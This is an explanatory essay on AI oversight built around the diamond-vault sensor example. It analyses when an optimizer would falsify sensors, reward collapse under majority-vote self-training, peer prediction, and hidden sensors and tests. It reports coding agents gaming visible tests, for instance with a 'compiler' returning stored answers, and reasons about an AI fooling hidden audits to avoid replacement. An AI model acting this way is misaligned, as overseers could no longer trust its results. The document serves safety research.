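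An overseer could respond by rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, the reward would have to exceed 55 to make reporting more attractive than falsification, and a reward that large might lead an agent to report that tasks are impossible when they are only difficult. If better-separated channels cut the chance of a successful falsification to 50%, falsifying would be worth only 10, and a much smaller reward for an honest report would be enough.

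## What an optimizer learns when agreement is rewarded

The calculations so far treat an optimizer's skill at tampering as fixed. Training can change that skill, because a system gets better at whatever increases its reward. An overseer who compares channels must therefore decide whether the comparison should affect the reward.

The overseer can reward agreement itself, so that the system earns reward whenever the channels match, whatever the readings are. The overseer can instead make agreement a condition, so that the channels must match and also show a good outcome. Taking the minimum of several readings does this. A third option is to use agreement only as an audit, where the reward ignores the comparison and a person uses it only to decide whether to trust the system. The same three gauges and the same residual test can serve any of these purposes, but the system's incentives differ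 in each case.

### Penalizing a mismatch

Suppose the diamond vault has three accurate sensors. The AI scores 1 if all three read "good", 0 if all three read "bad" and −1 if they disagree. Honest work saves the diamond 30% of the time. When it fails, all three sensors read "bad" and the AI scores 0, so honest work scores 0.30 on average.

The AI could instead let the diamond go and try to falsify all three sensors. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability f, independently of the others, and a failed attempt leaves an accurate "bad" reading. The sensors then all read "good" with probability f³ and all read "bad" with probability (1 − f)³. Otherwise they disagree. The average score is

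f³ − 3f(1 − f)

| Chance of falsifying each sensor (f) | All read "good" | Mismatch | All read "bad" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 27% | 73% | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% | −0.63 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 48% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 27% | 0.1% | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 3% | practically 0 | 0.94 |

Tampering beats honest work once f is above about 0.87. Without the penalty, the threshold would be about 0.67, so the penalty does protect against moderately skilled falsifiers. Increasing the penalty from 1 to 10 raises the threshold to 0.98. But an AI that never fails never incurs the penalty, however large it is.

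The penalty therefore deters weak falsifiers and selects for strong ones. A developer who trains many systems and keeps the highest scorer will choose one that falsifies each sensor 99% of the time and scores 0.94 on average, rather than an honest one that scores 0.30.

Real sensors are noisy, so the penalty for disagreement also falls on honest work. If each sensor is wrong 5% of the time, they disagree 14% of the time even when nobody tampers with them. The average score for honest work drops from 0.30 to 0.11. Successful tampering replaces a noisy reading with a clean one, so the threshold for f falls to about 0.81.

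The penalty for mismatched readings does not deter tampering if all the sensors share one database. A successful attempt to alter the database makes every sensor appear to read "good", and a failed one leaves them all reading "bad". The sensors agree either way, so tampering beats honest work if it succeeds more than 30% of the time.

### Crossing the penalized middle

Many AI systems learn by trial and error, with training making actions that score above average more common. If such a system can falsify each sensor half the time, its attempts to tamper average −0.63 and its honest work averages 0.30, so training makes the attempts rarer. The system would need practice to raise its success rate on each sensor from 0.5 to 0.87, but it gets less practice as training continues.

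Even a system that always tampered could fail to get better at it. The average score is lowest at f = 0.41, so a system that starts below this point will score worse after each small improvement in its skill. Training in small steps will therefore push it towards not tampering.

A system that plans can skip these stages. It might work out from the sensors' documentation how to falsify all three, rehearse on a copy, and leave the real ones alone until it expects to succeed 95% of the time. It doesn't need to be rewarded for partial success along the way. The overseer would also get no warning, because the system would go from genuine readings to complete falsification with no period of mismatches in between.

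The difference between the two kinds of system is not sharp. A trial-and-error learner could learn the necessary skill on other tasks, where nobody penalizes it. It could also stumble on one trick that nearly always works, and training would then reinforce that trick even if most other tampering failed. Today's agents learn by trial and error during training but can also plan within a task, and the ExploitGym agents shared their discoveries with one another. It would be unwise to rely on the penalty for partial tampering to hold back agents like these.

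### Models that vote on their own answers

The closest experiments reward a language model for agreeing with itself. The model answers the same question many times, and a program finds the most common final answer. Each response that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. Researchers like this *majority-vote reward* because it lets them train on questions without supplying the correct answers. The reward depends only on agreement, so a wrong answer earns 1 if it is the most common.

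Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that is old by late-2026 standards. At each training step, the model gave 32 answers to each of 16 questions. They used three training sets and tested the model on competition problems it had not trained on. With each set, training roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak. With two of them, the peak essentially matched the one reached by training on the true answers.

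The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as it did with true answers, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every question with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that always giving the same answer is an optimal strategy for the reward they used, since a model that does so always agrees with itself. Zhang, Yao and colleagues likewise note in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) that a model could earn the reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

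Others have seen similar results. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. In their tests, only models specialized in mathematics benefited from majority voting. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition came to agree much faster when it was trained on those problems with majority voting than with true answers, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

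### How agreement feeds on itself

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better engineering could prevent the collapse. They compared five rewards based only on a model's own outputs, including majority voting and several measures of confidence, and varied four training settings. Nearly every version improved at first and later got worse. The most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 steps.

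They also derived a formula for the process. Let p be the share of a model's responses that give the majority answer. The best the model can do in one round of training is to raise this share to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model. With β = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64 after one round and 0.83 after two. A real training step goes only part of the way, but in the same direction.

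The formula doesn't depend on whether the majority answer is true. Suppose 40% of the responses give the same wrong answer and 35% give the right one. After one round, the right answer's share falls to 21%, and after two it falls to 10%. The wrong answer's small lead becomes overwhelming, although the model has received no new evidence for it.

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and considered a question settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. When two answers start with similar probabilities, chance in the first few samples can put the initially less likely one ahead, and the reward then widens its lead. On hard questions, the answer that ended up ahead was often wrong. In runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled questions later switched to another answer.

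An overseer who wants to prevent a wrong majority has to act early. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method called TTRL-Guard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. But it notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers, so agreement gives no independent guarantee that they are correct.

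### Why training helps before it harms

Training can teach the model more than each question's majority answer, because a training step combines many questions and what the model learns from some of them affects its answers to others. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that this explains the early gains. In their account, the effects of correct answers add up because they push the model in a common direction, while wrong majority answers to different questions push it in unrelated directions and mostly cancel.

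To test this, Wilson and colleagues changed some of the correct labels for one model's responses and measured how far this turned the direction of the training step. A score of 1 means the direction stayed the same, 0 means the new direction is unrelated to the original, and a negative score means the step moves the model the wrong way.

| Labels changed | Chosen at random | Chosen by a rule about response length |
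|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random scores slightly exceed 1 because they are estimates corrected for noise. With a fifth of the labels wrong, training can be almost unaffected or badly misdirected, depending on whether the errors follow a pattern. As with sensors that share a flaw, a pattern in the errors can matter more than their frequency.

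The majority-vote errors behaved like random ones, but Wilson and colleagues examined only about the first 20 steps of training. Even then, training on true answers did better. On one test, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after training on majority votes, and to 84.5% after training on true answers. If a model drifts towards a stock answer, its errors also stop cancelling out, because it makes the same mistake on almost every question.

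Whether training collapses depends partly on the number of problems. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Repetition alone doesn't explain the collapse, because every run processed 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

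He and colleagues suggest that a model can reach agreement on a few problems by memorizing an answer to each, which leaves its general behaviour mostly unchanged. With many problems, its behaviour has to change more broadly. A stock answer, like a trick shared by many agents, also earns more reward when it covers more tasks.

### What this says about sensors

In these experiments, each model's channels were its own responses, so it could change all of them by answering differently, without having to break into anything. No channel measured the truth independently. An AI guarding a diamond would have to find a way to alter each camera, and a partly successful attempt would leave a mismatch between them. The experiments also rewarded agreement on any answer, whereas the vault's sensors must all indicate a good outcome.

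The experiments therefore resemble a vault in which one access point controls every sensor and takes almost no effort to use. They show that in this situation ordinary training can lead an optimizer, in small steps, to falsify every measurement without a plan or any wish to deceive. How often an optimizer would succeed with sensors that are separate and hard to alter can't be determined from these experiments.

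### Ways to stop the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems and used the true answers to track accuracy on them. They found that this accuracy peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on other tests, so a small labelled set can show when to stop if it is kept out of the reward. But stopping at the peak gave only about 75% of the accuracy that training on true answers eventually reached. Early stopping also requires some true answers, which an overseer may not have for tasks that no human can do.

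Another remedy is to stop the model from changing what counts as agreement. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on each question, stored the results, and trained on those fixed answers. Training became much more stable and achieved similar accuracy. With fixed answers, always answering 1 earns reward only on questions whose stored answer is 1.

The stored answers can be wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer and found that Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science when 70% of the labels were wrong, although Llama models got worse at 50%. For some models, a wrong but fixed label may thus do less harm than one the model can influence. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as votes by the current model, delivered much less of the useful training signal.

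Training on easier problems also helps prevent collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the easiest third of DAPO, the model went through the problems three times without collapsing and performed about as well as a model trained on true answers to the whole set. They suggest that on hard problems, the model can learn to agree with itself more easily than it can learn to solve them. Whether the vault AI should tamper likewise depends on whether tampering is easier than doing the task.

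Some researchers have tried to make agreement more informative. Zhang and colleagues reward responses whose intermediate steps already point towards their final answer. A small Llama model trained this way scored 51.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 51.8% when trained on true answers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) let several different models vote together and came within 3.6% of the performance achieved by training on true answers. These methods make a stock answer harder to reach or less rewarding, but the votes still come from the models being trained, and different models can share errors.

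He and his colleagues think it is more promising to base the reward on something outside the model, such as running code or checking a formal proof. Such a check stays equally reliable as the model changes. They tried an intermediate version with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solving the puzzle is hard but checking a solution is easy, so they let the model check its own solutions. Around step 200, the model's verdicts became less accurate as training began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model continued to get better at the puzzle.

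For a physical task, the equivalent is to reward the reading of a sensor that the optimizer cannot alter or deceive.

### Paying people to agree

Economists have studied a similar problem with people. A company might pay strangers to rate products or grade essays when it can't check their work. *Peer prediction* is a family of methods for paying each person according to how their report relates to other people's.

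Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, use each rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, and pay the rater according to the forecast's accuracy. They prove that honest reporting is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying while everyone else is honest. But Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, note that some such schemes also have equilibria in which everyone always reports "good" or everyone always reports "bad", and that at least one of these pays more than honest reporting.

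Suppose two graders each earn 1 whenever they agree on an essay. Half the essays are good, and a grader who reads an essay judges it correctly 80% of the time. If both read the essays and report honestly, they agree 68% of the time. If both write "good" without reading anything, they always agree, so they earn more and do no work, but their grades give no information about the essays. Neither has any reason to change, because a grader who started to read the essays and reported honestly would agree with the other only half the time.

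Dasgupta and Ghosh reduce this advantage by using many questions. They reward two graders for agreeing on the same essay but subtract the agreement expected from the graders' reports on other essays.

| What both graders do | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement expected from other essays | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always write "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
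| Write "good" or "bad" at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Honest work now earns the highest reward of the three. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that under their scheme no equilibrium yields a higher reward than full effort and honest reporting. Their result covers yes-or-no questions, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extends the approach to questions with more than two possible answers.

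Blind agreement is still an equilibrium in the example, because a grader who reads the essays while the other always writes "good" also scores 0. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that a small chance of meeting a trustworthy grader can remove this equilibrium. If there is a 1% chance that the other grader is honest and equally accurate, honest reading earns 0.0018 on average against 0 for blind agreement. The company can scale up the payments until the difference is worth the effort of reading, and it doesn't have to know which grader is honest. With the simple payment for agreement, always writing "good" would still earn far more despite the 1% chance.

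However, comparing across questions fails if the graders can coordinate on an irrelevant feature that varies between essays. For example, they might write "good" whenever the title begins with a letter from A to M. If half the titles do, the graders always agree on the same essay but agree only half the time on different ones. They score 0.50, almost three times what they would get by reading the essays honestly.

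Likewise, if a language model's reward subtracted the agreement between its answers to different questions, the model would gain nothing by answering 1 to everything. But it could earn almost full reward by answering each question with the last number in it. The theory is about separate people who each choose their own reports. An optimizer that controls every sensor is more like one person filling in everyone's reports, because it can choose whatever pattern of readings scores best.

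### Keeping the comparison as an audit

These problems suggest leaving the comparison out of the reward. Suppose the vault AI earns 1 if the first sensor reads "good" and 0 otherwise, and the owner separately checks whether the other two sensors agree. The AI now has more reason to tamper, because falsifying the first sensor earns more on average than honest work if it succeeds more than 30% of the time. But it has no reward-based reason to touch the other two sensors, which will reveal the tampering.

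| Chance of falsifying each sensor | Agreement is a condition for reward | Agreement is only an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The AI works honestly | The AI falsifies the first sensor, and the other two expose it |
| 0.95 | The AI tries to falsify all three and leaves no mismatch 86% of the time | The AI falsifies the first sensor, and the other two expose it |

Making agreement a condition of reward prevents tampering by weak systems but hides it in strong ones. With an audit, tampering is more common, but the overseer can see it. An audit is therefore worthwhile if the overseer can test the system where losing a diamond does little harm, but not if a single loss would be a disaster. Studies in 2025 and 2026 found a related danger in rewarding models for a good verdict from a monitor, as some learned to keep misbehaving in ways the monitor didn't detect.

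Keeping the audit out of the reward removes the training pressure to fool it, but a system that plans may have other reasons to. If it expects the owner to replace it after a bad audit, it may falsify the other two sensors as well, much as the ExploitGym agents tried to defeat a transcript check that was never part of their score. An audit is harder to anticipate if the system doesn't know which sensors the overseer will consult.

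An audit can also become part of training by accident. Suppose a developer discards each version of a system that fails the audit and trains another. If 80% of versions tamper, and the audit misses 5% of those but passes every honest one, then tampering falls from 80% of all versions to 17% of those that pass. But if every version tampers, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of the first 20 will pass. The developer should therefore record how many versions failed before one passed, and treat a long run of failures as evidence that the version that passed is tampering too.

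## Hidden, random and later-added sensors

An AI that plans may falsify the readings of every sensor it expects the owner to check, so an audit is more useful if it uses channels the AI did not plan for. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano discusses several such proposals and credits them to John Maxwell, Rohin Shah, Ramana Kumar and a researcher known as Davidad. He gives at least one counterexample to each, but claims only that these failures are possible, not that they are likely.

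### The proposals

Maxwell's first proposal is a *held-out sensor*, which the owner keeps out of the AI's reward and, if possible, hides from the AI. In the vault, the owner might install a microphone on a closed circuit and listen to it in secret. If the footage shows a quiet room while the microphone picks up a drill, the owner has caught the tampering.

The owner can't install every sensor that might help, so Maxwell's second proposal is to predict the readings of sensors that nobody has built. Shah also suggested this idea and raised an objection to it. During training, the owner repeatedly places a camera at random positions and angles, and the predictor learns to forecast what it records. The owner can then enter any position and angle to get a forecast for a camera there. Maxwell would extend this to other kinds of sensors, described in words. An AI could search for a hypothetical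 sensor whose reading would change the owner's verdict, such as a scale showing that a visitor left the vault heavier by the weight of a diamond. Christiano considers this search very similar to the main idea in Kumar's and Davidad's proposals.

Placing real sensors at random can also help, because the AI then cannot work out their locations from the owner's habits.

The last proposal is to investigate after the AI has acted. The owner believes the diamond is safe and asks a second AI to design an experiment that would prove otherwise. The second AI might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty.

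### Would the AI bother to fool a hidden sensor?

An AI earns nothing by falsifying readings that don't affect its reward, and John Wentworth gives a formal version of this argument in *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*. Wentworth's predictor learns to forecast all the sensors, including the held-out ones. A separate planner picks the actions A that maximize

E[u(scored readings after the plan)], given A and the scored readings before it

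where u is the score. The held-out readings do not appear in this formula, so the planner is indifferent between fooling only the scored camera and fooling everything. If fooling the held-out sensors takes any effort that could make the camera footage more convincing, the planner will leave them alone. The owner can compare the predicted readings before approving the plan, while the diamond is still in the vault.

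This argument covers only deliberate falsification. One commenter points out that if a held-out camera is next to a scored one, a screen placed far from both will fool the held-out camera by accident. Another adds that the problem gets worse as the number of scored sensors grows. With a grid of cameras and only a few held out, the easiest plan is probably to fool all of them, for example with a counterfeit diamond. A held-out sensor is therefore most useful if it measures something the scored sensors don't, as a seismograph would.

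A human thief wants to fool the owner and doesn't care about the AI's score, so the thief has a reason to falsify every sensor. Wentworth suggests using earlier readings as the held-out data. If the diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief doesn't know about, the fake will lack it. This fails if the thief used the real diamond to produce the false picture, or put up the screen before the first reading. A thief who can run the predictor can look up its forecast and do something else, and then there may be no solution even in principle.

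### When the AI works out that the sensors exist

Christiano's first counterexample concerns a *reporter*, a model that people train to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They hope extra sensors will help them give it correct training answers. But the reporter can match those answers by predicting what a person would conclude from the readings, whether or not the conclusion is true. If people consult more sensors, it can learn to predict those readings too, possibly with little extra computation.

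The AI might notice the hidden sensors, or use the owner's past behavior to infer where they are. Even if it isn't certain, it can predict what a sensor would show and assume that the owner will see it.

Coding agents already reason about checks they cannot see. The ExploitGym agents prepared for a transcript check that OpenAI had not implemented. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that agents took the evaluator into account when writing their code in 8.8% of training runs. This did not seem to help, since they passed the tests in 56% of those runs, compared with 60% of all runs.

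A commenter on Christiano's post assumes that operators control the data their AI learns from. If all that data predates the new sensors and reveals nothing about the operators' past actions, the AI is unlikely to plan for those particular sensors. The commenter also suggests an idea they call half-baked, which is to train the scoring model to rely on a hidden sensor, then give it the same uneventful recording from that sensor whenever it scores a plan. No plan could then score better by fooling the real sensor.

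Christiano answers that it is hard to remove knowledge of a whole kind of sensor from a capable model without making it less useful. A model that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that people can build microphones. Operators may be able to hide where a particular microphone is, but this is easier with an AI trained on fixed recordings than with an agent that can search the building's files.

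### How many hidden sensors are enough?

Suppose any sensor that the AI overlooks will expose the falsification. If each of n hidden sensors escapes its notice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each sensor goes unnoticed | 1 sensor | 5 sensors | 20 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 67% | 99% |
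| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If an AI has a 50% chance of overlooking each sensor, independently of the others, five sensors catch the falsification about 97% of the time. If that chance is only 5%, five sensors catch it 23% of the time, and the owner would need 59 to reach 95%.

The formula assumes that the AI has to find each sensor separately. If a single purchase record reveals all of them, the chance of catching the falsification is the chance that the AI misses the record, however many sensors there are. If the AI can also find sensors without the record, that chance is multiplied by the chance that it misses at least one sensor. If the AI misses the record 70% of the time and each of five sensors half the time, the audit works 68% of the time, and adding sensors cannot raise this above 70%.

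Random placement makes a purchase record less useful to the AI, especially if the owner chooses the locations after the AI has committed to a plan. Suppose there are 100 possible locations and the AI can falsify sensor readings at 90 of them. Five randomly placed sensors have a 42% chance of including at least one that the AI can't falsify, and 20 sensors have a 90% chance. But if the AI uses a replica that looks right from all 100 locations, placing cameras randomly doesn't help.

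### Asking about a sensor that nobody built

During training, the predictor forecasts readings only from sensors that exist. If the owner later asks about a camera in an empty corner, the predictor may be able to infer that no camera is there. Christiano worries that it will then forecast what the data would contain if someone had entered a description of a nonexistent camera. That forecast might be unrelated to what a camera in that corner would have recorded.

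To give the intended answer, the predictor would have to reason about a situation that its evidence shows to be false, which its training never required. Making it assume that the camera exists could also produce strange forecasts, because there is strong evidence that the camera does not exist. The problem is worse for sensors that people could not have built.

A commenter replies that some of these failures would be easy to spot, because the forecast might be nothing but static. The commenter also suggests training examples that teach the predictor to ignore a sensor's absence:

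1. A camera films the vault before anyone has installed a microphone.
2. The owner installs the microphone and records the sound.
3. The predictor learns to forecast that sound from the earlier footage, in which there was no microphone.

Another suggestion is to ask what image would form if the light passing through a pinhole at one position fell on a flat surface at another, which is a question about geometry instead of a camera.

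Christiano answers that the predictor might learn to forecast whatever process the operators used to produce the training examples. If that process can be fooled, the forecasts will contain the same errors. To Christiano, training a system to say what an ideal sensor would show seems to run into the same problems as training it to say what is actually happening.

Another commenter suggests avoiding nonexistent sensors by having a separate AI write instructions for building each sensor. The predictor would then forecast a future in which someone follows the instructions, and the owner could test the design elsewhere first. Some of these sensors could include an action, such as sending a bystander into the vault and filming what happens. The commenter doubts that any falsification could defeat every small set of advanced sensors, and asks for a specific example of one that could.

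### Experiments after the event

The AI may also have falsified the instruments an experiment relies on. Christiano describes two ways this could happen. The sensors that record the result may give false readings, with no sequence of actions that would repair them. Or the AI may control the equipment that carries out the experiment, so the owner sees something other than what was proposed.

The owner could try using the sensors and equipment that the AI depends on, since sabotaging them should also hurt the AI. But by then the AI may be acting through other tools or copies of itself. It could also alter a video so that it looks innocent to people but still carries the information the AI needs. In some situations it might accept being less capable to hide what it did.

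The experiment can also be a form of tampering. An AI asked to reveal a problem could design an X-ray machine that shows an empty vault whether or not the diamond is there. If the AI can produce this evidence for any vault, it doesn't help the owner decide what happened in this one. The owner could insist on procedures simple enough for a person to understand, but there may be no simple procedure that exposes a sophisticated falsification.

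Christiano then considers judging a vault by how quickly someone could make it look suspicious. The hope is that revealing existing tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it in an honest vault. But suppose that if an AI spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, someone needs N steps to undo the work and reveal the problem. To complete the example, suppose also that faking the evidence in an honest vault takes 80 steps. If the AI spends more than 900 steps tampering, revealing the problem takes more than 80 steps, and the tampered vault looks safer than the honest one.

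| Steps the AI spent tampering | Steps needed to make the vault look suspicious |
|---|---|
| None | 80, by faking evidence |
| 200 | 10, by undoing the tampering |
| 500 | 40, by undoing the tampering |
| 900 | 80, by undoing the tampering |
| 1,100 | 100, by undoing the tampering |
| 2,100 | 200, by undoing the tampering |

The test catches an AI that spent 200 steps tampering with the vault. But if the AI spent more than 900, the vault seems safer than an honest one, and the most heavily tampered vault seems safest. This assumes that the tampering also makes new evidence harder to fake. If faking it still took 80 steps, the heavily tampered vault would look exactly as safe as an honest one, and the test would still fail.

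Making evidence harder to fake forces the AI to do more work but doesn't solve the problem. If faking the evidence took 500 steps, the AI would need more than 5,100 steps in total, which could be enough to stop an AI with limited time.

### Can the owner keep adding sensors?

A commenter asks why anyone should mind tampering that people can never detect, as long as the AI has not corrupted the people themselves. Christiano partly agrees, because the Alignment Research Center hopes to rely on people who can deliberate under good conditions about what to do. But someone must then make sure that those people really are deliberating and that the cameras aren't showing a false picture of them.

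The commenter replies that operators could keep adding sensors after the event until the difference between fooling every sensor and being honest no longer matters. Christiano had described the weakness of this approach in a comment on Maxwell's proposals. If operators need useful readings from sensors that really exist, they still have to build many of them and hope that the AI can't tamper with them all.

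Sensors added later do have one advantage, since the AI may have to prepare for instruments that nobody has invented yet. But this helps only if the evidence lasts. A glass replica will still be glass in ten years, but nobody can go back and measure how much electricity a power plant delivered last Tuesday. Even if a new sensor reveals the theft, it may be too late to recover the diamond.

### When hidden readings affect training

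A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that the hidden sensor works as a precaution only once. If it reveals tampering, the commenter says, the developers should shut the project down, because adjusting the AI until the mismatch disappears would make the hidden sensor's check part of training. Wentworth agrees.

Another reader thinks a hidden sensor loses its value gradually, with each failure making the next pass a little less convincing. Responding to a failure with a completely new approach should reduce that value less than making a small adjustment would. The developers could also keep a second set of hidden sensors and consult it only after a system passes the first set.

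Matt MacDermott explains the difference between testing and training in *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In his example, Bob wants to find a French speaker. If he asks strangers to translate a phrase, the first to succeed will probably speak French. But if he first puts up a poster offering £1 million for the translation, people who don't speak French will look it up, and a correct answer is no longer evidence that someone speaks French. Even without such an incentive, a weak test may not help much. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, only about 2% of those that pass are aligned.

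A response, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training already rewards many imperfect signs of good behaviour. It argues that developers should train on some of these signs and hold others back. The signs they leave out of training determine how well they can measure alignment later.

Statisticians have the same problem with a *holdout set*, data that an analyst sets aside to check a conclusion. Suppose 1,000 systems guess at random on a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions. On average they get 50 right, but the best will typically get about 66. If the developer keeps that one, its score on a new set of questions will fall to about 50. The first score was misleading because the developer used it to choose the system, even though no system saw the questions.

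*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) reports that this happens in competitions run by Kaggle, where scores on a test set that competitors have used repeatedly are often inflated compared with scores on one used only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a partial remedy. The analyst never sees the holdout data and can only send questions to an algorithm that controls what the answers reveal. This provably prevents overfitting, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the amount of data, and a vault with three hidden sensors has very little.

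### How often visible tests pass and hidden ones fail

Developers often check a coding agent with hidden tests, which are a software version of held-out sensors. The agent can run the visible tests as it works, and the developer runs the hidden ones afterwards.

Gabor and colleagues held back about 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. On 145 clearly stated problems, 4.2% of Claude Code's solutions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.7% for Gemini. Of these nine solutions, four were honest attempts that missed something, three used shortcuts that worked for many inputs, and only two were clear cheating. Three other shortcut solutions passed all the hidden tests.

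In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a simple parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden ones combined features in ways the instructions already required. The agents, now several generations old, passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

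| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A "compiler" that looked up stored answers | 97% | 0% |
| An earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% |
| A database whose features did not work together | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates programs into instructions a computer can run. The first compiler in the table only recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs for them. The search procedure selected it over the genuine compiler because it did better on the visible tests. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents built parts that worked separately but not together, as in the database.

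The gaps were generally larger for bigger programs and weaker models, and more searching did not reliably close them. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues reprint, the share of attempts that improved the visible score without improving real performance rose from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100.

Differences in the tasks, agents and hidden tests may each explain part of the contrast with Gabor's results. Gabor and colleagues held back a random sample of similar tests, while Zhao and colleagues wrote tests of a different kind. Likewise, a second camera beside the first is easier to fool than a seismograph.

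### What hidden tests miss

Hiding the tests may not help if the agent can see the results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library, and scored them with 222 hidden tests. In six runs, the agents never had access to the tests, and produced real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the tests and see which ones they had passed, but could not see the tests' code.

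Eleven of those twelve runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of them, at least one major part of the library was missing or unused, because the agent had put the tested behaviour directly into a demonstration page. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the library's code for resizing columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed in one such run, while 12 failed in a run with a genuine library. The one agent that had access to the tests but never ran them built a real library and passed 161.

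The study covers only one task and two agents, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that a hidden check can become much less useful as an audit even if the agent learns only which tests it passed. The score still measured the page's behaviour accurately, but it became a poor indicator of whether the library worked.

Hidden tests can also have the same blind spots as visible ones. A fixed set of tests "checks only the behaviors its authors anticipated" (*TestJack*, 2026). *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a fix to Django, a toolkit for building websites, that changed how the software handles special characters. The tests checked only the function that the fix altered, not another function that processes web addresses and also needed to change, so an incomplete fix passed them all.

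Zhao and colleagues found a larger example in a compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard collection of more than 900 test programs but scored only 83% on their own hidden tests. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard collection contained only valid programs, so holding back a random part of it would not have revealed the problem.

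Tests of finished code can't detect cheating that produces a correct program. The Qwen Team reports in *The Verification Horizon* that agents retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of training runs, and that 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% overall. A record of the agent's actions can reveal this kind of cheating.

Tests written after the work is finished can find what earlier ones missed. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined AI-written fixes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. For each fix, an auditor wrote new tests to look for differences from the human developer's solution. These tests overturned 26.8% of the fixes. An auditor who can see the finished work before choosing a test has an advantage over one who must choose in advance, and the vault's owner would have the same advantage.

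But a solution can differ from the developer's and still be correct. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two AI judges to identify tasks whose tests require details missing from the instructions. When they relaxed those tests, 61% of 2,186 previously failing fixes passed. A developer who treats every failed hidden test as cheating will therefore accuse many honest agents. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, required more direct evidence of cheating when they tested models on ordinary programming problems. A second model checked each solution for answers copied from the visible tests or fixed values that would work only on those tests.

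## Detecting tampering from the reason the sensors agree

If a falsification covers every sensor, including the hidden ones, the readings alone can't reveal it. But the AI in the diamond vault uses a predictor to forecast what the sensors will show before anyone carries out a plan. The predictor may forecast the same footage for a plan that stops the thief and for one that puts a replica on the pedestal, yet reach the two forecasts by different calculations. An overseer who can inspect those calculations may be able to tell the two plans apart even though the readings match exactly.

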